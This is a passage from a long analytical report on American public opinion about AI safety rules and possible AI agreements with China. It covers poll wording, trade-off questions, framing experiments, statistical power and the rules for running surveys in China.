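That is a large shift for one argument, but it may overstate the argument's effect in a campaign. Respondents heard only one side, and because they answered the same question before and after a warning, they could guess which answer the sponsor wanted. Even after the warning, limits led by 17 points. Since 43 percent feared a Chinese lead more but only 33 percent ended up favoring full speed, at least one respondent in ten had that fear and still didn't want to race. The poll is probably older than the others here, because the group presents a 2022 White House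 blueprint as the likely basis for future rules.

Americans can also want both AI safety and AI leadership without contradiction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81 percent thought that safety should take priority over staying ahead in the innovation race, and 69 percent thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. Because the two shares add up to 150 percent, at least half of the respondents must have given both answers, if everyone answered both questions. In Gallup's polling, 80 percent favored keeping rules and 79 percent favored an American advantage, so by the same calculation at least 59 percent favored both.

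The 69 percent looks much higher than the result of the AP-NORC poll from the same month, in which slightly under half rated competing with China as highly important. The scale probably explains this gap too. Quinnipiac's 91 percent for guardrails combines the 74 percent who answered "very important" with the 17 percent who answered "somewhat important". If the question on China had the same answers, the 69 percent includes people who consider competition only somewhat important.

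Thirty percent of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. El Balad reports that 14 percent wanted them to continue at the present pace and 5 percent wanted them to speed up. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, most Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Taken literally, these two views are compatible only if China slows down as well.

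### From rules at home to a deal with China

In these polls, four in five Americans would accept slower AI for the sake of safety. Supporters of a US-China agreement might infer that Americans would also accept it if China slowed down too, but that doesn't necessarily follow.

The argument has some force. Setting aside the case where only China slows down, there are three possible outcomes: both countries press ahead, only the United States holds back, or both hold back. In a trade-off question, people choose between the first two. A joint safety agreement is meant to bring about the third, which should reduce the danger at least as much as holding back alone and weaken the US position relative to China less. So anyone who prefers holding back alone to pressing ahead should like the agreement even more.

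A verified joint limit should also appeal to some of the two in ten who chose rapid advance in the December Fox poll. That option was worded as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, and a limit on China would address part of that concern. Change Research's March 2025 survey also found that a majority favoured slowing China's AI development. A verified joint limit would slow it, although most of that majority probably had export controls in mind.

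But the argument depends on Americans trusting China to keep its promise, and most don't. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. People who hold this view would expect a joint agreement to hold back only the United States.

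Most Americans say they would accept falling behind China under domestic AI rules, but they may object more to falling behind because China cheated on an agreement. American leaders would look foolish for having been deceived, whereas accepting limits at home would have been the country's own choice. Congress can loosen domestic rules that prove too burdensome, but leaving an agreement would damage diplomatic relations. An agreement with inspections would also let foreign officials into American companies, which no domestic rule requires.

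In the May Fox poll, 80 percent of voters put protecting the public ahead of innovation. When asked to choose between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting independently, 51 percent chose coordination and 49 percent chose independence. If all 1,002 respondents answered both questions, at least 29 percent put public protection first and also wanted the United States to act on its own, which is more than a third of those who chose protection. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination and about six in ten Republicans wanted independence, so the two parties agree much more about protecting the public than about working with other governments.

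The Fox question asked about "other countries" without naming China. Respondents probably thought of allies first, so naming China could well lower the 51 percent. But respondents who chose independence were rejecting coordination in general, and they might still accept a specific agreement if they heard its terms and liked them.

Support for safety also shrinks when a question moves from a principle to something the country might do. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead. When the same people were asked about slowing AI down, 55 percent thought it would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Most of those who favored safety but didn't support a slowdown seem to have been unsure, and an argument about China could sway them.

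The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll came closest to a question about limits on both countries. Half of its respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Only 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The first option would restrain China through American power, without China's agreement. People who support it may oppose a treaty that gives Chinese inspectors equal rights. In the same poll, 63 percent favoured making it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China.

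In its December poll, Fox asked voters how concerned they were about ten issues. Sixty-three percent were extremely or very concerned about AI, up seven points in two years, but AI still ranked eighth, behind issues such as inflation at 90 percent, the price of healthcare at 86 percent and the federal deficit at 71 percent. People answering a trade-off question weigh only AI safety against AI leadership. Neither is most voters' first worry, so a voter who picks safety in a poll may not mind much if the government picks leadership.

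## What Americans say about AI agreements with China

Few pollsters have asked Americans directly about working with China on AI, and those who have report large majorities in favour. But respondents could say yes without accepting any trade-off, foreign inspectors or the risk that China would break its word. No pollster appears to have published results on the most demanding kind of joint safety agreement, a limit that both countries accept and check.

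### Working with China on AI risks

YouGov ran the most direct poll between 10 and 14 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. It interviewed 1,000 registered voters for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media, which helps advocacy groups with their communications.

The sponsors' headline was that 85 percent of registered voters support working with China to mitigate AI risks. The China Review News Agency, a Hong Kong outlet, reported that the figure came from a question with only two options. The United States could manage AI risks responsibly and work with China to reduce them, or it could put advancing AI as fast as possible first. Voters who wanted careful AI development but no dealings with Beijing had no option that matched their view, and they probably chose the first because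 it mentioned managing risks responsibly.

In a 2025 Gallup question that didn't mention China, Americans favored safety rules over speed by 80 to 9 percent. The NTI result was no lower, though it should have been if cooperation with China put many people off. Either most Americans don't mind working with China on AI safety, or most respondents were answering the safety half of the NTI question. The published figures don't show which is true.

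In another question, 79 percent said it was in the interest of US national security to work with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism. The question combined these threats, and much of the support may reflect concern about nuclear weapons, since 83 percent also supported engaging with China to prevent a nuclear arms race. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, but about three-quarters of Republicans also favoured cooperation.

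Only 34 percent of voters thought the United States should treat China as an opponent in developing AI, including 46 percent of those aged 65 and over and 15 percent of those under 30. In the Chicago Council's March poll, 58 percent called China a rival or an adversary in general. Some Americans who see China that way may not want to treat it as an opponent on AI, but this is a guess because the two polls used different samples and wording.

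Republicans gave a similar answer when the question named Trump. In May 2026, the month of his trip to Beijing, 77 percent of Republican voters supported him directly negotiating a set of AI rules with China, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that has urged the White House to require tests of advanced AI, sponsored the poll, which had a sample of 750 and a margin of error of ±4 points (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026).

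In the same month, about six in ten Republicans told Fox News that the United States should regulate AI independently of other countries. Trump's name probably explains much of the difference, because it is an elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader about which position to take. Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked about government tests of AI systems before release, which it described as a plan Trump was considering, and support was again 77 percent. His name would probably have the opposite effect among Democrats. The Los Angeles Times reported that 67 percent of all adults in the September AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

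All of these results belong to the first step of cooperation, talks. A voter can favour negotiations and reject whatever comes out of them.

### Common rules and an international agency

NTI's poll also came close to covering the third step, common safety standards. Eighty-two percent supported the United States and China agreeing on shared safety rules to lower the chance of someone using new technology to make or modify dangerous pathogens. But the question was about biology, and AI is only one of the technologies such rules might cover. The AI Policy Institute's June question on shared standards was about AI itself, but it referred to "other countries" rather than China.

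The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has asked about more powerful institutions. It puts respondents in the position of lawmakers by having them read a short briefing, judge arguments for and against a proposal, and then say what their elected officials should do. Experts from both sides review the text beforehand.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2024) surveyed 3,610 registered voters and found that respondents favoured the United States working to set up an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The report notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both called for a similar agency. If China joined, the agency would oversee both Chinese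 and American projects, which would go beyond common standards towards verified limits. However, respondents were judging a global agency, and few of them are likely to have thought through what Chinese membership would involve.

The same team's question on autonomous weapons is the best test so far of public support for a binding rule. It described a treaty that would ban weapons able to fire on targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce it. In summer 2025, 74 percent of 1,202 adults favoured the treaty, including 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

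Respondents had first read that enemies who used such weapons could get the upper hand if the United States constrained itself and its allies, and that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, while between 74 and 81 percent found those for it convincing. Many people accepted that the treaty had a real drawback and still wanted it. The 74 percent support is therefore stronger evidence than a higher figure from a question that gave no opposing arguments.

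One weakness is that the sample came from opt-in panels, with a response rate of 7.9 percent. Support had also fallen from 81 percent in 2024. The drop is too large to be chance alone (the margin on the difference is about ±3.4 points), but the 2024 poll sampled registered voters and the 2025 poll sampled all adults, which may explain part of it. People can also support a ban on killer robots while opposing a limit on the AI systems that American companies sell.

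### Pauses, bans and the nuclear comparison

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on development until developers could prove advanced AI safe. The institute's summary of the question names no other country, so the result doesn't show whether people had in mind a pause by American companies or by everyone.

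The survey also asked who should decide on the development of AI that matches or exceeds human experts. International scientific organisations were among the top choices, along with national regulators and independent scientific organisations, while technology companies came fourth, the Future of Life Institute reported. Americans might accept inspections by a body of scientists more readily than inspections by Chinese officials, though trust in international scientists doesn't imply trust in the Chinese government.

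*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an academic survey, asked respondents to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with a statement supporting a worldwide ban on any data centre big enough to train AI that surpasses human intelligence. The one-sentence statement describes the fourth step, a reciprocal limit, but does not mention inspections or cost. The researchers then averaged the answers with those on two other bans, one on AI smarter than humans and one on sentient machines. The combined score measures general support for bans, so a high score would not show that people want a global rule.

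Americans can support limits shared with a rival, as they do on nuclear weapons. NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reports that when the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in early 2026, 91 percent of Americans, including 89 percent of Trump voters, supported capping both countries' arsenals. YouGov ran the poll for the same two sponsors.

Nuclear limits have advantages that an AI limit would lack. Americans had lived with them for fifty years, so a cap meant keeping something familiar. Nuclear weapons also have no commercial use, whereas a cap on AI would reduce companies' revenue and might delay products that people want. The poll still makes it harder to argue that Americans will reject any deal with a government they distrust.

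### What "international" means to respondents

Researchers have often reported public support for international AI governance. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview by the British research organisation GovAI, describes this support as general across surveys. GovAI's 2018 survey included a statement on cooperating with China. A newer study covers both the United States and China and has a much better design.

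*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, July 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 2,012 American and 2,036 Chinese respondents came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals. Each proposal's features are assigned at random, so if people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the reason.

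Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Every proposal had one of two values on three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation
- its authors, who were either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, which was either the "national level" or the "international level"

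Across the seven countries, respondents chose safety proposals 12 points more often than innovation proposals. The gap in favour of international regulation was roughly 3 points.

These gaps understate how strongly people preferred one option when the two proposals in a pair differed on that feature. The survey combined three two-way features into eight possible proposals and never paired a proposal with itself. Each proposal could therefore be paired with seven others, three of which had the same level, so in 3/7 of the pairs respondents had no choice to make about level. If w is the share who picked the international proposal when the levels differed, the reported gap equals (4/7) × (2w − 1). A gap of 3 points gives w ≈ 0.53, so people preferred international regulation by about 53 to 47, a mild preference. The same formula gives about 0.60 for safety, which had a gap of 12 points.

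The average also hides differences between countries. Brazilians, Germans, Indians, South Africans and Britons preferred international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because of their countries' competitive position, as researchers have found with trade. Their conclusion that governments are out of step with what citizens want is therefore weakest on this feature for the American and Chinese governments, which would have to make a deal.

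The proposals didn't name China or any other partner. An American reading "international level" could picture a treaty with China, rules among allies or the United Nations, and each would appeal to different people. So the study doesn't show that Americans are indifferent to an agreement with China. It also doesn't show that Chinese respondents oppose one with the United States, since even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint of the rating scale. The preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, the subject on which Trump and Xi have come closest to a common rule.

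### Partners in building AI

Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project asked how the United States should develop its AI technology. Vigers and Lall report that 42 percent preferred partnering with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14 percent preferred working independently. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to prefer the broad coalition, by 58 to 30 percent, but only 19 percent of Republicans preferred working independently.

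Gallup did not offer any rival country as a partner. The 61 percent who chose one of the two alliances were choosing joint development, the last step, but with countries they already trust. Some may have seen an alliance as the best way to beat China. The result shows that Americans don't insist on building AI alone, but it doesn't measure support for building it with China.

RAND's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, and one of the answers was the broader term "multinational partnership". *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that "none of the above" was the most popular answer. More than half of those who chose an institution picked either a multinational partnership or one between government and business. The large undecided group suggests that many Americans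 have no view yet, and that much of the support among the rest may be soft.

The researchers also modelled how people's other views related to their choice, holding age, income and sex constant. People who thought monitoring AI was more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. People more worried about a Chinese lead were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. The estimated odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership were about six times higher for someone with the greatest worry than for someone with none. A single survey can't show that the worry causes the choice, but the result suggests that people who fear China would be the hardest to win over to an institution that includes it.

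### A better question about a verified limit

The AP-NORC interviews, from 24 to 28 September, overlapped with the announcement of the incident channel on the 26th, but the published account of that poll includes no question about the channel. These surveys also don't cover joint development with China or a limit on AI systems that each country could check. The lack of data on such a limit matters most, because it is the step where public opposition seems most likely.

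Pollsters asking about a verified limit on AI should tell people what each side would give up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed proposal for such a limit, acknowledges that it would forgo useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information during verification, and cause losses for industry and financial markets. Pollsters can't fit all of that into a question, but they should mention the lead and the sensitive information because opponents would certainly raise both. They should also mention what China would give up, or people may picture only American companies stopping.

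Pollsters also have to explain how inspectors would catch cheating. In a 2024 poll, America's New Majority Project found that only 4 percent of Americans had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. But inspections exist because the parties don't trust each other, so someone who expects China to cheat might still support a deal if she thought inspectors would notice in time.

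People would then need to know what happens after a breach. If the United States could leave at once and resume training, the worst outcome is losing a few months. If it had to go through a long dispute process, the loss could be much larger. Finally, respondents should read an argument against the deal that its opponents would recognise as their own, as in the Maryland surveys, with the order of the two sides varied at random. A question along these lines might read:

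> Some people want the United States and China to agree not to train AI systems more powerful than today's until both governments accept that it is safe. Companies in both countries would have to stop work on their most advanced systems. Inspectors from each country would visit the other's largest data centres. If one side broke the agreement, the other could leave at once and start training again. Supporters say that stopping alone would not make Americans safe, and that inspectors would notice a project this large. Opponents say that China could hide a project and overtake the United States, and that its inspectors could learn American secrets. Do you support this agreement, oppose it, or are you not sure?

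Even this version would give only one number, which would depend on the pollster's choices, such as how confident the supporters sound about inspections. A split-sample experiment would be more useful. One group could read the full question and another a version without inspections, and the difference in support would show how much verification matters to voters. A third group could read a version with "other countries" in place of "China", which would show how much of the opposition is about China.

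A pollster needs about 1,570 people for each version of a question to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions, and about 2,900 if weighting reduces precision as much as it did in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. A conjoint experiment needs fewer people because each person answers several times. Lundgren and Tallberg got about 18,000 choices from 2,012 Americans, though nine answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from nine people. The same design could vary the inspections, the penalty for a breach and the partner country at once.

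## How racing and shared-risk wording change the answers

A warning about a Chinese lead cut support for AI limits by 16 points in the America's New Majority Project poll, but the same people answered before and after the warning. A split-sample experiment is a fairer test of how much wording changes answers.

Only one experiment appears to have tested how racing and shared-risk wording affect American support for cooperating with China on AI. Zhang and Dafoe ran it for the research organization now called GovAI and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that three short articles barely changed what people wanted.

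### How a frame works

A voter asked about an AI agreement with China answers from the few beliefs that come to mind, perhaps that China breaks its promises and that an AI accident could cross borders. A question that opens by mentioning the AI race makes the belief about China easier to recall. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman call this an emphasis framing effect, in which people give more weight to whatever consideration the message stresses.

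A simple sum expresses the idea:

attitude = Σ vᵢ × wᵢ

Here vᵢ is how good or bad the proposal looks on consideration i, wᵢ is how much that consideration counts, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a voter rates an agreement +2 for making AI safer and −2 for making America lose its lead. If the two count equally, her attitude is 0 and she is neutral. A racing frame that shifts the weights to 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for the lead lowers her attitude to −0.8, and she tells the pollster she is opposed.

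She has learned nothing new about the agreement. If someone convinced her that inspectors would protect the American lead, the −2 itself would change, which is closer to what people usually mean by changing one's mind.

Shifts in how much weight people give a consideration are easy to undo. In experiments on other political subjects, Chong and Druckman found that opposing frames of similar strength tend to offset each other. When days or weeks separated two messages, most people leaned towards the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A poll that presents one argument and asks its question seconds later probably measures the frame's effect near its peak.

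### Three articles about an arms race

YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe between 6 and 14 June 2018 and matched them down to a sample of 2,000. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a striking result.

All respondents first read the same prompt. It told them that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. About a quarter read nothing more. The others read one of three short articles:

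- **The nationalist article** argued that the government should spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China and should work with American technology companies, particularly for the military. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **The arms-race risk article** warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not understand or control, and that this could cause a rapid, automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
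- **The common humanity article** repeated that warning word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but thought that researchers could still create AI for the good of the world.

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should make a serious effort to work with China against the dangers of the race, even if that meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

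Few later polls have both named China and stated a downside for the United States, so the cooperation statement is still useful. But it gave two examples of cooperation, joint work between American and Chinese laboratories (a form of joint development) and common safety standards (a joint safety agreement). Someone who wanted only one of these could agree with the statement, so the answers don't show which kinds of cooperation people supported.

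The table combines the published "strongly" and "somewhat" answers. The remaining respondents, more than a third of the sample on each statement, were neutral or didn't know.

| Article | People | Agreed: invest | Disagreed: invest | Agreed: cooperate | Disagreed: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
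| Arms-race risk | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

About half of respondents agreed with each statement, whatever they had read. The nationalist article argued for military investment but did not raise support for it. Neither warning about the race clearly raised support for cooperation. The only statistically significant effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the arms-race risk article reduced support for military investment.

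The results may be weak partly because the comparison group was not neutral. People who read no article had still just read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more framing to what they had already read. Zhang and Dafoe did not test a version without the race, and it might have produced quite different answers.

### Wanting both

Americans in 2018 did not treat arming and cooperating as opposites. The correlation between support for investment and support for cooperation was −0.05, so one answer barely predicted the other. Polls in 2026 found something similar, with large majorities wanting both AI safety and a strong position against China.

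Zhang and Dafoe also report that 29 percent of those who favored cooperation favored more military investment too, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation. Across all four groups, 48 percent agreed with the investment statement, so about 48 percent of cooperators should have agreed with it if the two answers were unrelated. A figure of 29 percent would mean that cooperators were clearly less supportive of military investment than other people. The 29 percent may be a share of a different group than the text states. The correlation uses every step of the answer scale and is probably the better guide.

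The correlation between support for the two policies was −0.12 among people who read the arms-race risk article and −0.06 among people who read no article. Zhang and Dafoe took this as a sign that the article made people see the policies as alternatives. But with about 500 people in each group, the difference would have to be about 0.12, twice what they found, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

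### What the "27 percent" measures

The arms-race risk article lowered the share of people who agreed with the investment statement from 49.4 to 46.1 percent, a little over three points. Zhang and Dafoe report this as a 27 percent decrease in agreement, which readers could easily mistake for a 27-point drop or for a quarter of supporters changing sides.

The 27 percent instead matches the relative difference in average agreement scores. The researchers scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree", and assigned the whole sample's average score to people who didn't know. Under those rules, the published tables give an average of about 0.61 for people who read no article and 0.45 for those who read the arms-race risk article. The difference, 0.17 using unrounded averages, is 27 percent of 0.61.

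That percentage depends on the number the scale starts from. If the same answers were numbered 1 to 5, the averages would be 3.61 and 3.45, and the drop would be less than 5 percent. It is clearer to say that the article lowered the average by 0.17 points on a scale that spans four points. Most of the change came at the ends of the scale, as the share answering "strongly agree" fell by five percentage points and total disagreement rose by six.

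### How small an effect the experiment could find

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups of n people, the true difference has to be at least about

2.8 × √(2 × 0.25/n)

when roughly half the people in each group agree. The 2.8 combines the 1.96 of the usual significance test with another 0.84 for the 80 percent chance. With n = 500, the result is about 8.9 points, before any loss of precision from weighting. If an article had truly shifted support by five points, the experiment would have had only about one chance in three of noticing.

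The true effects could still be large enough to matter to a politician. The nationalist article lowered support for cooperation by 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about ±6, so its true effect could be anything from a fall of nearly nine points to a rise of nearly four. The arms-race risk article raised support by 1.8 points, with a similar margin. The experiment does rule out a swing of 15 or 20 points, at least for texts this short.

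There is also reason to doubt the one effect the experiment found. It compared readers of each of three articles with people who read no article, on two statements. That makes six comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one of them looks real by luck. Elsewhere in their report, Zhang and Dafoe guard against this by dividing the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which would make it 0.8 percent here. A rough calculation from the published tables suggests that if the article had no effect, a difference this large would still appear about 1.5 percent of the time, so the result would not meet the stricter threshold.

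The common humanity article gives a stronger reason to doubt that the warning about an out-of-control race changed minds. It contained the same warning, yet its readers supported military investment as much as people who had read no article. Musk's remark about a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the fear, but the result could also be due to chance. Pooling the readers of both articles gives a fall in support of about 0.09 on the four-point scale, with a margin of error of about ±0.12.

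Given the weak results, Zhang and Dafoe thought that warnings about the race would have to state explicitly that investing in military AI makes cooperation with China less likely. They suggested testing opinion articles or videos, which give people more to absorb than two paragraphs.

### Where Americans thought cooperation was possible

Respondents to the same survey estimated how likely it was that the United States and China *could* cooperate on five issues, with each person rating three. The average estimate was highest, at 48 percent, for making sure that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, and lowest, at 40 percent, for preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy. In the published answers, the averages were about 45 percent for preventing AI cyber attacks, about 43 percent for banning lethal autonomous weapons and about 40 percent for protecting people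 who lose their jobs to automation.

These figures are averages of people's guesses about how likely cooperation was. Although Americans' average guess for cooperation on safe AI was 48 percent, only 28 percent of them thought it more likely than not, 32 percent thought it less likely than not, and the rest chose the middle or didn't know. On surveillance, 18 percent thought cooperation more likely than not and 45 percent thought it less likely than not.

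About as many people supported cooperation as thought it had a fair or better chance of working. This comparison can't show whether pessimism reduces support, but it suggests that many Americans judged the idea on its merits without being confident that it would work.

The survey also had a random half of the sample rate American AI research and the other half rate Chinese AI research. Forty-six percent thought American research was above average or the best in the world, and 53 percent thought the same of Chinese research. The belief that China is at least level with the United States therefore predates recent news about Chinese models, and a racing frame that warned of falling behind would already have sounded plausible to many people in 2018.

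### Eight wordings for oversight at home

In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways to see whether the majority would hold when the wording changed. Five questions made people choose between oversight and a lighter approach, and the other three asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Question | For oversight | Against it, or for the lighter option |
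|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led ones | 62% | 24% |
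| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Oversight won by at least five to two on all eight questions. The institute that wrote them campaigns for tighter rules, so it had a reason to look for a consistent majority. Still, a majority that depended on one favorable phrase would probably have disappeared on at least one question.

The 19-point range overstates the effect of wording, because the questions describe different policies. Someone can want safety standards and still not want a security agency to run the tests. The two items closest in meaning are mandatory safety testing before release, at 71 percent, and a formal review process before release, at 65 percent. The effect of wording here is perhaps six points, and some of that may be chance.

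Wording may also have affected the parties differently. Republicans favored national-security testing more than Democrats did, by 65 to 56 percent, while Democrats favored government-led standards more, by 67 to 61 percent. Each party's margin of error is about ±7 points, so neither gap is certain. If the gaps are real, a pollster who describes an agreement with China as a security measure would overstate Republican support for it.

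None of the eight questions was about China. The institute separately asked about shared international standards, including opponents' warning that China would carry on without restrictions, and found 55 percent in support and 26 percent against. Support was only four points lower than for the least popular of the eight domestic wordings. The warning about China may have reduced support, but international coordination may also be less popular than domestic rules regardless of the warning. The institute asked only one version of the question, so the two effects can't be separated.

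### Experiments with longer texts

Newer framing experiments have mostly varied how good or bad AI sounds, without mentioning a rival country. They help show how strong a framing must be to change people's answers.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested one-sentence messages, some with pictures, in a nationally representative online survey. One message said AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and another said it could end humanity. The messages changed support for developing AI only slightly, from 58 percent among people who saw no message to 59 percent after the hopeful one and 55 percent after the frightening one.

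In May 2024, another team of American researchers tested mock news articles of more than 400 words on 3,165 people from an opt-in panel. One article described how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other emphasized harm in the same areas. On a scale from 1 to 7, the hopeful article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the frightening one lowered them by 0.80. The frightening article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points, and the hopeful article did not change it.

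The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group had no article and couldn't be screened this way, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable. The people who remained in the article groups had read the text, which most voters don't do with most news.

The two experiments with articles had similar effects on policy views. The 0.21 change and Zhang and Dafoe's 0.17 are each about 4 percent of the length of their scales, while the 0.80 change in expectations is 13 percent. Reading about AI's dangers seems to change what people expect from the technology much more than what they want the government to do about it.

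Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey may explain why fear of AI did not lead to support for cooperation in 2018. People who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred rules that put safety before innovation. People who favored solving global problems together, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, more strongly preferred international rules to national ones. These are associations, but if they are causal, shared-risk wording would increase demand for safety and do little to increase willingness to pursue it jointly with China. A campaign for a joint safety agreement would then also need to explain why safety at home depends on Chinese restraint.

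No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to see a race argument, a shared-risk argument or neither, and then asked them about China. Separate polls, such as the Change Research poll that Swartz reported and the Politico poll that Goddard reported, are a poor substitute because they differ in more than their wording.

### A moved percentage and a changed mind

Support for a policy can change with the alternative a poll offers, even if people's views stay the same. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57 percent supported a ban on local data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but only 38 percent supported the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centers with guardrails.

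A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban next and no rules least can consistently support the ban when the alternative is no rules and reject it when guardrails are offered. The 19-point drop shows how many people have that kind of preference, and is little evidence of how easily people are swayed. Likewise, if support for safety falls when the alternative changes from "faster innovation" to "staying ahead of China", some of the fall comes from people who sincerely care more about staying ahead of China than about faster innovation.

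Framing in Chong and Druckman's sense differs because it changes the emphasis but keeps the options the same. The experiments described here are evidence that emphasis can shift answers slightly, for a few minutes, among people who have heard one side. To show that an argument changed minds, researchers would need to find the effect again weeks later, and among people who had also heard a counterargument.

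Another check is whether related answers moved together. If the article on arms-race risk had convinced readers that the race could end in nuclear war, they should have wanted less military investment and more cooperation. Support for investment fell slightly, but support for cooperation hardly changed. This looks more like a passing reluctance to spend on weapons than a new view of China.

Outside a survey, people hear these arguments repeatedly, from sources they trust or dislike. The racing frame has circulated in Washington since 2017, when China published its plan to become a world leader in AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads about the race. Years of repetition could have a much larger effect than one article. They could also have made the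 arguments so familiar that one more article adds nothing, which may partly explain why Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist text had so little effect.

A modern version of their experiment would need a group that reads nothing about a race, a group that reads both sides, and a second interview about a month later. It would also need to be much larger. If 70 percent of participants return for the second interview, each group would have to start with about 2,240 people to end with the 1,570 needed to detect a five-point difference.

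## How the Chinese public is surveyed and how far to trust the answers

An American who wanted to run that experiment in China would need a licensed firm to field it and official approval of the questionnaire. She also could not be sure that respondents were saying what they thought. Researchers have measured how much Chinese respondents hide on questions about the Communist Party, but nobody appears to have done so for questions about AI.

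### Permits and questionnaires

The main rules on foreign-linked surveys in China are in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004). They cover any survey that foreign people or organizations commission, pay for or help to run, and any survey whose results are shared with them. A Chinese university that polls the Chinese public and passes the data to an American partner is therefore covered. Foreign people and organizations may not run surveys in China themselves and must work through an institution with a special licence.

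A licensed firm can ask about cars or phones for a foreign client without further permission. Questions about society, which would include attitudes to the United States or to AI policy, need approval for each project. The firm submits its contract with the foreign client, its plan and the questionnaire. The statistics office has 20 working days to decide and can take ten more. Any later change to the questionnaire requires a new application, so a pollster probably could not ask about a summit the week after it happened.

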